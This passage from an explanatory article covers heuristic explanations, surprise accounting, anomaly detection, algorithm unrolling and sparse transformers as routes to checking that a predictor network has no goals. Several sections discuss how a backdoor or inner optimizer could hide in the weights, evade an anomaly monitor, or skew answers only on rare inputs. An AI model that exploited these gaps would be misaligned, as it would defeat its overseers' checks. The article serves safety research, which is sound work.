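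ARC adds that proving something has no structure is generally hard. Mathematicians believe that each digit appears equally often in π, for example, but nobody has proved it. ARC suggests treating the digits as random until someone finds a reason not to, which gives a best guess of one in ten for each. It calls this kind of argument a heuristic explanation. Such an explanation assumes there is no structure beyond what people have pointed out, and may change if they find more. For Max-of-K, an ARC visitor, Gabriel Wu, wrote a heuristic explanation that estimates the error terms instead of proving limits on them. Its estimates were much closer to the networks' true accuracy than the proven guarantees were.

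ARC proposes to grade these explanations by surprise accounting, which measures in bits how many coincidences remain:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

In ARC's example, a circuit of logic gates has eight yes-or-no inputs and always outputs "true". There are 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs, so without an explanation there are 256 coincidences of one bit each. Someone might first notice that the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three times in four on random inputs. Noticing this costs one bit, because the gate could have been an AND, and each output is then worth only log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits. A closer look shows that the bottom half of the circuit mirrors the top half, with every gate arranged to give the opposite result. One half is therefore always true, and the last gate always outputs "true":

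| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND mirrors an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The two kinds of surprise correspond roughly to the length of a proof and the weakness of its guarantee, but the surprises share a unit, so researchers can add them. The total also gives a way to judge a bag of heuristics. ARC says even a lookup table is a good enough explanation if no other has a lower total.

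A heuristic explanation is easier to obtain than a proof because it assumes that unexplained parts don't conspire. That assumption is dangerous when the concern is an inner optimizer. ARC hopes to make it safe by searching thoroughly for structure. It wants to optimise the explanation alongside the network during training, so that the explanation can track how the network and any backdoor in it developed. Researchers would then have more to work with than the finished weights, in which a backdoor may be undetectable. ARC was still designing algorithms to do this when it described the plan.

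One compromise, discussed in the interview with Filan, is to prove what can be proved about the structured parts of a network and use random sampling for the rest, for example by checking a random selection of entries in the attention table. The result would hold with high probability instead of certainty, but the randomness would come from the researchers' choices and not from an assumption about the weights. Gross thought this was promising but hadn't worked out the details. One complication is that several paths through a network share the same matrices, so errors in different paths aren't independent.

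### Flagging outputs with an unexplained cause

ARC lists mechanistic anomaly detection as one use for heuristic explanations. Researchers explain why a network behaves as it does on ordinary inputs, then monitor the network in use for outputs the explanation doesn't cover.

In the fault example, the explanation might be that the network multiplies a message from the prior by a message from the test. If the network reported 0.30 after a positive test when the messages implied 0.82, the monitor would flag the answer. It would also flag a normal-looking answer of 0.82 if the messages implied only 0.50 and some other component had supplied the rest.

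This could help with rare misbehaviour, because researchers wouldn't have to find the dangerous input in advance. The monitor would only need to detect it when it arrived. But if an inner optimizer was already active on ordinary inputs, it might become part of the explanation, and the monitor would then treat its influence as normal. The monitor might also raise many false alarms. Yip and colleagues add that anomalies are harder to detect in parts of the network that an explanation leaves free to vary.

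### The theorem that a claim of no goals would need

A proof that a Predictor has no goals would need two parts. Write N(x) for the probability that the network gives on input x, A(x) for the probability that a named inference algorithm gives when it uses the parameters found in the network, and logit for the log-odds. The theorem would say:

1. |logit N(x) − logit A(x)| ≤ ε for every permitted input x.
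2. A(x) = A(x′) whenever x and x′ differ only in a way that should not matter.

For consequence-invariance, the differences in part 2 would be relabellings of future events that leave the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. If both parts hold, the network's answers to x and x′ can differ by at most 2ε in log-odds, because each is within ε of the same number.

In the fault example, suppose x and x′ describe the same positive test, but operators are nearby only in x′. The graph of Fault and Test has no variable for the operators, so belief propagation gives 0.82 both times. If ε is 0.01, the network's two answers can differ by at most 0.02 in log-odds, which is about a third of a percentage point here. A network that answered 0.82 in one case and 0.30 in the other would violate part 1.

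Part 1 concerns only the network's outputs. If it held for every permitted input, nobody would need to know whether the network passed messages inside, and Part 1 could replace premise 3 as well as premise 1. The mechanism would still matter in practice, because knowing it makes the proof short enough to check. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible questions of 1,000 tokens, too many to check one by one. The largest ε designers could accept would depend on how the errors accumulate over many answers.

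Part 2 is easy for a graph of two variables but hard for a general Predictor. Researchers would also have to reason about the large learned components among the Predictor's parameters, and they would need a formal rule for when two questions in ordinary language differ only by a relabelling of the future.

Existing compact proofs establish neither part, because they give lower bounds on average accuracy. Suppose a network correctly names the largest of four numbers, except that it answers 0 whenever the first number is 7. It is wrong on one sequence in 64, so its accuracy is about 98.4%, and a guarantee of at least 95.3% would hold. That guarantee allows about 787,000 wrong answers, all of which could be on sequences someone had chosen. To rule out any wrong answers, the guarantee would have to exceed 99.999994%.

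Accuracy is also the same whether a network gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. But a guardrail that compares risks with a threshold needs the actual probability.

Perfect accuracy would not establish part 2 either. The forecaster that steers Bengio and colleagues' random walk is right about every probability it publishes, but its forecasts change when up and down are swapped, so part 2 fails for it.

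The methods behind these proofs are closer to part 1 than the theorems are. Gross and colleagues' proofs divide the inputs into groups and assume the worst case within each group. Gross told Filan that this strategy can therefore give extra weight to rare inputs, or address the claim that no bad input exists, although the guarantees might be much worse. Wu and colleagues calculate how far the network can be from an idealised one on each question, and Yip and colleagues' limit holds for every input. However, none of these networks performs probabilistic inference.

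Researchers could test the smallest inference networks on every possible input, so they wouldn't need a compact proof. Mohammadpour and Franke's task has three families, eight combinations of values and six orders, which makes only 144 complete sequences. Anyone with the weights could run them all and find the largest error exactly. The transformers that Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained on tree data have 4¹⁶ possible input sequences, or about 4.3 billion, and running them all is also feasible for networks of that size. But those networks matched belief propagation less closely on random sequences than on sequences that the tree had generated. The largest error over all 4.3 billion could therefore be too big for a strong theorem, and researchers would then have to narrow the permitted inputs or train a better network.

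## Can a network be built so that its algorithm is known in advance?

Engineers can build a network whose layers carry out the successive steps of a known iterative algorithm, and use training to set some of the constants. Researchers call this algorithm unrolling. If the network has no other parts, nothing outside the algorithm's steps can affect the output, so premise 3 holds by design. Premises 1 and 2 then depend on the values that training gives the constants.

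### Unrolling a sparse coding algorithm

Sparse coding describes an input x as a sum of a few directions from a fixed dictionary, as a sparse autoencoder does. The strengths z of the directions are those that minimise:

½ ‖x − Dz‖² + α Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The columns of the matrix D are the directions, and the two terms are an error and a penalty like those used to train a sparse autoencoder. If the input contains random noise and the prior favours strengths near zero, the best z is also the most probable one. Finding it is therefore an inference problem, although the answer is a single explanation and not a set of probabilities.

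The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) starts from z = 0 and repeats this step:

z ← h(z − (1/L) Dᵀ(Dz − x))

Dz − x is the current error, and the step changes each strength in the direction that reduces it. The function h then moves every strength towards zero by θ = α/L, and sets to zero any that is smaller than θ. L is a constant large enough to stop the steps from overshooting. Multiplying out the bracket turns the step into two matrices and a threshold:

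z ← h(Wx + Sz), where W = Dᵀ/L and S = I − DᵀD/L

Here I is the identity matrix. W measures how well each direction matches the input, and S makes similar directions reduce each other's strengths. Take two directions, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.8, 0.6), with α = 0.2 and L = 2. If the input is d₁, the best strengths are (0.8, 0). ISTA gives (0.40, 0.30) after one step and (0.59, 0.18) after five, and the strength of d₂ reaches zero at step 15.

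Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, fixed the number of steps in advance and treated W, S and θ as weights to learn. They trained the network to reproduce the best strengths for small patches of natural images, which they had computed with a conventional method. The table compares its error with that of FISTA, a faster version of ISTA:

| Method | Error, 100 directions | Error, 400 directions |
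|---|---|---|
| FISTA, 1 step | 21 | 22 |
| Learned, 1 step | 1.50 | 2.45 |
| Learned, 3 steps | 0.98 | 2.12 |
| Learned, 7 steps | 0.52 | 1.62 |

FISTA needed 18 steps to match one learned step with 100 directions, and 35 steps with 400. Each learned step can involve more arithmetic, so the learned method saves less computation than the step counts suggest. Gregor and LeCun also unrolled coordinate descent, which updates one strength at a time. Their abstract reports that the learned version reached the same error as the original with a tenth of the computation.

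### What training does to the matrices

The learned network is faster because it only has to work on inputs like those it was trained on. As an invented example, suppose every training input is a multiple of d₁ or of d₂, never a mixture. Training could then set S to zero, θ to 0.2 and W to the inverse of D. For the input d₁, this network gives the exact answer, (0.8, 0), in one step. For d₁ + d₂, it gives (0.8, 0.8), but the best strengths are (0.89, 0.89). Its layers still have the form of ISTA, but the estimated strength of one direction no longer affects the other's, and extra steps change nothing.

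Real training may not go this far, but the learned matrices do drift from their original meaning. Gregor and LeCun removed about 80% of the connections in S, and the error rose only from about 1.6 to 2.0. *Ada-LISTA* (2020) points out that the trained network takes the signal as input but not the dictionary, so any information it uses about the dictionary is built into its weights. *Understanding the Learned Iterative Soft Thresholding Algorithm with matrix factorization* (2017) describes earlier work in which letting the weights differ between layers improved the approximations, although the original algorithm repeats the same step.

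When it drifts, the network also loses ISTA's guarantee of getting closer to the best answer the longer it runs. Gregor and LeCun warn that their network may not keep getting closer if someone runs it for more steps than it was trained for. Later work recovered part of this guarantee. *Learned Interpretable Residual Extragradient ISTA for Sparse Coding* (2021) credits a 2018 paper with the first proof that one variant converges linearly, meaning the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step.

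A simpler remedy is to use the learned network only for a first guess, which the unmodified algorithm then refines. Gregor and LeCun suggest this for coordinate descent when people need accurate answers. Because the algorithm reaches the same minimum from any starting point, it removes any bias in the guess, much as importance weights correct a biased proposal. In the invented case, two ordinary ISTA steps move (0.8, 0.8) to (0.888, 0.888). This remedy loses some of the speed and works only when the exact algorithm is practical to run.

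### Belief propagation with learned weights

*Learning to Decode Linear Codes Using Deep Learning* (Nachmani, Be'ery and Burshtein, 2016) unrolls belief propagation for error-correcting codes. A sender adds redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can infer the original bits from a noisy signal. Each bit is a variable in the factor graph, and each parity check is a factor that allows only combinations in which a certain group of bits has an even sum. The factor graphs of the codes they studied have many loops, so ordinary belief propagation counts some evidence more than once and decodes poorly.

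In ordinary belief propagation, a bit adds up the log-odds it receives from the signal and from its other checks. Nachmani and colleagues gave each term a learned weight:

message = w₀ × (log-odds from the signal) + Σ wⱼ × (log-odds from check j)

With every weight equal to 1, the decoder is belief propagation, so the best weights can't do worse. A smaller weight can reduce the influence of a message that loops have made unreliable. The trained decoder matched belief propagation's error rate at a signal-to-noise ratio up to 0.9 decibels lower, equivalent to about 19% less signal power. Five rounds with learned weights did as well as 50 rounds of ordinary belief propagation.

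For one code, however, the trained weights ranged from −0.8 to 2.2. If a check's message favours a bit value by 4.5 to 1, a weight of 2.2 makes it count as 27 to 1 in favour, and a weight of −0.8 makes it count as about 3 to 1 against. Discounting repeated evidence explains weights between 0 and 1, but not weights outside that range. Engineers could keep the weights between 0 and 1, so that training could discount evidence but never exaggerate or reverse it, though nobody in this work measured how that would affect decoding. Using the same weights in every round also limits how far training can move the network from the known algorithm. Nachmani, Marciano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Methods for Improved Decoding of Linear Codes*, found that this gave comparable results with far fewer parameters.

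Whatever its weights, the decoder has the same error rate for every message the sender might transmit, provided that the noise affects zeros and ones in the same way. Nachmani and colleagues could therefore train it on noisy copies of a single codeword, although one of their codes has 2⁴⁵ codewords (about 35 trillion).

A similar design could give a forecaster some consequence-invariance without relying on training. In Bengio and colleagues' random walk, let g(z) be any learned forecast of an upward step from position z. Engineers could publish this instead:

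½ × [g(z) + 1 − g(−z)]

Swapping up and down now swaps the forecast, whatever g has learned. The forecaster that steered towards 10 gave 0.75 at both 5 and −5, so the published forecast at 5 becomes ½ × (0.75 + (1 − 0.75)) = 0.5, and the steering disappears. A general Predictor would again need the missing formal rule for relabelling questions in ordinary language.

### Adding a free network

Belief propagation also fails when the factor graph describes the world wrongly, and learned weights on the same graph may not be enough to repair that. Garcia Satorras and Welling (2020), in *Neural Enhanced Belief Propagation on Factor Graphs*, ran a graph network alongside it. A graph network also passes messages between connected nodes, but learns how to compute them. After each round of belief propagation, theirs reads the messages and returns a correction:

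new message = old message × f_s + f_u

The number f_s only rescales the message, which has no effect after normalisation. The numbers in f_u are positive and can change the message's content. Training penalises their average, which pulls the hybrid towards plain belief propagation.

On a 96-bit code, the hybrid made the fewest errors when bursts of interference disturbed the signal, and nearly as few as the standard decoder when there were none. Another test used 16 yes-or-no variables on a grid, with extra interactions that the factor graph left out. The table gives the divergence from the true probabilities, where lower is better. Damping is a standard adjustment that reduces the effect of loops.

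| Method | Graph is correct | Moderate omissions | Large omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief propagation | 0.019 | 0.208 | 0.312 |
| Belief propagation with damping | 0.006 | 0.132 | 0.196 |
| Graph network alone | 0.014 | 0.117 | 0.166 |
| Hybrid | 0.009 | 0.106 | 0.170 |

The known algorithm, belief propagation, works best when its assumptions are right. As they get worse, the hybrid relies more on its free part, the graph network, and when the assumptions leave out a lot, the graph network does slightly better without belief propagation. So the hybrid differs most from its known algorithm where that algorithm is the worst standard for judging it.

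The free part, like the learned factors, could carry a goal. In the fault example, the test sends the message (0.9, 0.2). Adding 1.9 to the second entry changes the message to (0.9, 2.1) and lowers the answer from 0.82 to 0.30. If the network did this only on rare inputs, the average penalty would barely rise, so training would hardly discourage it.

A hard limit on each correction would work better than a penalty on the average. If no correction could change a message's log-odds by more than 0.1, the answer in the fault example would stay between 0.80 and 0.83. On a tree of yes-or-no variables, the answer's log-odds can change by at most the sum of the limits on the messages that feed into it. This worst-case bound grows with the graph. With 100 messages it would be 10, enough to change the odds 22,000-fold. A large graph would therefore need much tighter limits, which would probably remove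 much of the hybrid's advantage.

### Matching the network's parts to an algorithm's steps

A looser approach fixes the overall structure of a network and lets it learn each step. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, explain why this helps with the idea of algorithmic alignment. Suppose that replacing each of a network's n modules with a suitable function would make the whole network carry out an algorithm. The network aligns with the algorithm at level M if:

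n × (examples needed to learn the hardest of these functions) ≤ M

A small M means that every step is easy to learn. With three modules, of which the hardest needs 1,000 examples, M is 3,000.

Their main example is finding the cheapest route through a network of places. The Bellman-Ford algorithm repeats this update:

distance[k][u] = minimum over v of (distance[k − 1][v] + cost(v, u))

Suppose the direct path from A to C has length 5 and the path through B has length 1 + 1. A shortest-path algorithm that works in rounds estimates the distance from A to C as 5 in the first round and 2 in the second. A graph network has the same structure, because in each round every node combines information from the others. Its module only has to learn one update, while an ordinary feed-forward network would have to learn the entire loop.

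Xu and colleagues tested this on a game in which the answer is the cost of the best route and the network has to learn the costs. Only graph networks with at least four rounds did well on new cases. When the training set grew from 40,000 to 80,000 examples, the four-round network's accuracy rose by 23%, while the accuracy of a network without pairwise comparisons rose by 0.2%. Their theorem linking alignment to the number of examples assumes that engineers train the modules one after another and supply the correct intermediate values.

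Alignment makes an algorithm easy to learn, but doesn't ensure that the network learns it. Bellman-Ford needs seven rounds in this game, yet the four-round network scored 94%, almost as high as the seven-round network's 95%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a faster version of the algorithm. That is plausible, but they inferred it from accuracy and didn't look for the algorithm's steps inside the network.

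Other researchers go further and train networks to imitate each step of an algorithm. *Combinatorial optimization and reasoning with graph neural networks* (2021) describes early work of this kind by Veličković and colleagues. *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) lists three principles of the field, called neural algorithmic reasoning. The architecture should align with the algorithm, separate parts should encode the input, process it and decode the result, and training should supervise the intermediate steps.

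The usual benchmark, CLRS-30 (2022), covers 30 algorithms from a standard textbook. Networks are typically trained on problems with 16 items and tested on problems with 64. The first networks tested averaged only about 50% on the larger problems, and later designs scored considerably higher but did not solve the whole set. So even networks trained on each step of the correct algorithm often worked only on problems close to the training size.

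One reason is that the processor's internal state can hold much more than the algorithm's variables. A node in Bellman-Ford stores one distance, while a node in a typical graph network stores many numbers. In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) forced the network to move between a fixed set of states. They reported perfect test scores on several algorithms, and the restriction let them prove that the trained networks are correct on any input. This is the closest that trained networks have come to satisfying premise 1 by design, but the method requires a known algorithm and examples of each step.

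### A planner built the same way

Since planning and inference share their mathematics, the same methods can build a planner. Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, unrolled value iteration, which repeats the ordinary Bellman update for every state:

V(s) ← max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

R is the reward and γ is the discount. On a map divided into squares, the sum is a convolution whose weights describe the possible movements. Taking the maximum over actions is also a standard network operation. Tamar and colleagues repeated these two operations K times inside a larger network and let training determine the rewards and the movement weights.

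The designers trained the network mainly by imitation, to predict the moves of an optimal player on maps with random obstacles. On new maps of 28 by 28 squares, it reached the target 97% of the time, against 74% and 77% for two networks without a planner. One of those two predicted single moves slightly better (an error of 0.09 against 0.11), so accuracy on the training task didn't show which network planned. The imitation training used no reward for reaching the target, but the network still planned because the designers had built a planner into its architecture.

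The learned rewards illustrate the problem of reading slots by their labels. The movement weights were the same at every square, so the network couldn't represent a wall as something that blocks movement. It learned strongly negative rewards at obstacles instead. Someone reading its reward map would see an aversion to those squares, but the negative rewards stand in for a fact about which moves are possible. They are also an imperfect substitute. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) reports that such a network doesn't learn to rule out forbidden moves completely and often gets stuck and stops moving.

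A network whose algorithm is known in advance can therefore still have goals. But an auditor who knows the algorithm can find the planner and the numbers that hold its rewards, which nobody can yet do for a planner that arises on its own in a language model.

### Compiled programs and sparse weights

Engineers can also build a network without training it. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, takes a program and calculates the weights of a transformer that runs it. The program is written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the steps of a transformer. People know the algorithm in a compiled network because they wrote it, so these networks are useful for testing interpretability methods. But nobody knows how to write a program that predicts ordinary text well. Friedman and colleagues (2023) instead trained transformers on small tasks, under restrictions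 that let software convert the trained networks into readable programs.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make whatever a network learns easier to read, without choosing the algorithm themselves. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then found the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss.

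The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer detects a quotation mark and records whether it is single or double, and a later attention head copies that record to the end of the string. Another circuit determines whether to close one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would lower the average and cause mistakes. It did, and long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability.

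The explanations are still incomplete. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. For the bracket circuit, there are 283 connections, and the account omits components that have more than a thousand others. Each circuit took a researcher about a day to explain. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models.

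### What legibility costs

On narrow problems with a known algorithm, a network can often be made legible without losing performance. The unrolled networks needed fewer steps than the algorithms they came from, and the value iteration network did better on new maps than networks with less structure. This built-in structure replaces some of what a network would otherwise have to learn from data.

General prediction has no such algorithm to start from. Gao and colleagues instead train sparse models to be interpretable, and estimate that these need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. If an ordinary model took three months to train, a sparse equivalent would take 25 to 250 years on the same hardware. They found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and say that such models are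 unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. They hope to build interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights.

No design with a known algorithm is close to the scale of a general predictor. In LawZero's design, only the averaging over the Explainer's statements follows a known algorithm, and large learned networks compute everything else.

To use less compute, Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model to imitate an ordinary model only on a narrow range of inputs, such as those involving deception or goal-seeking. Learned maps, which they call bridges, translate between the activations of the two models. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, which became much more likely to output a single quotation mark.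 A second test, on a different feature, had a weaker effect. A safety argument would also need a limit on how far the two models can differ, because people would use the ordinary model.
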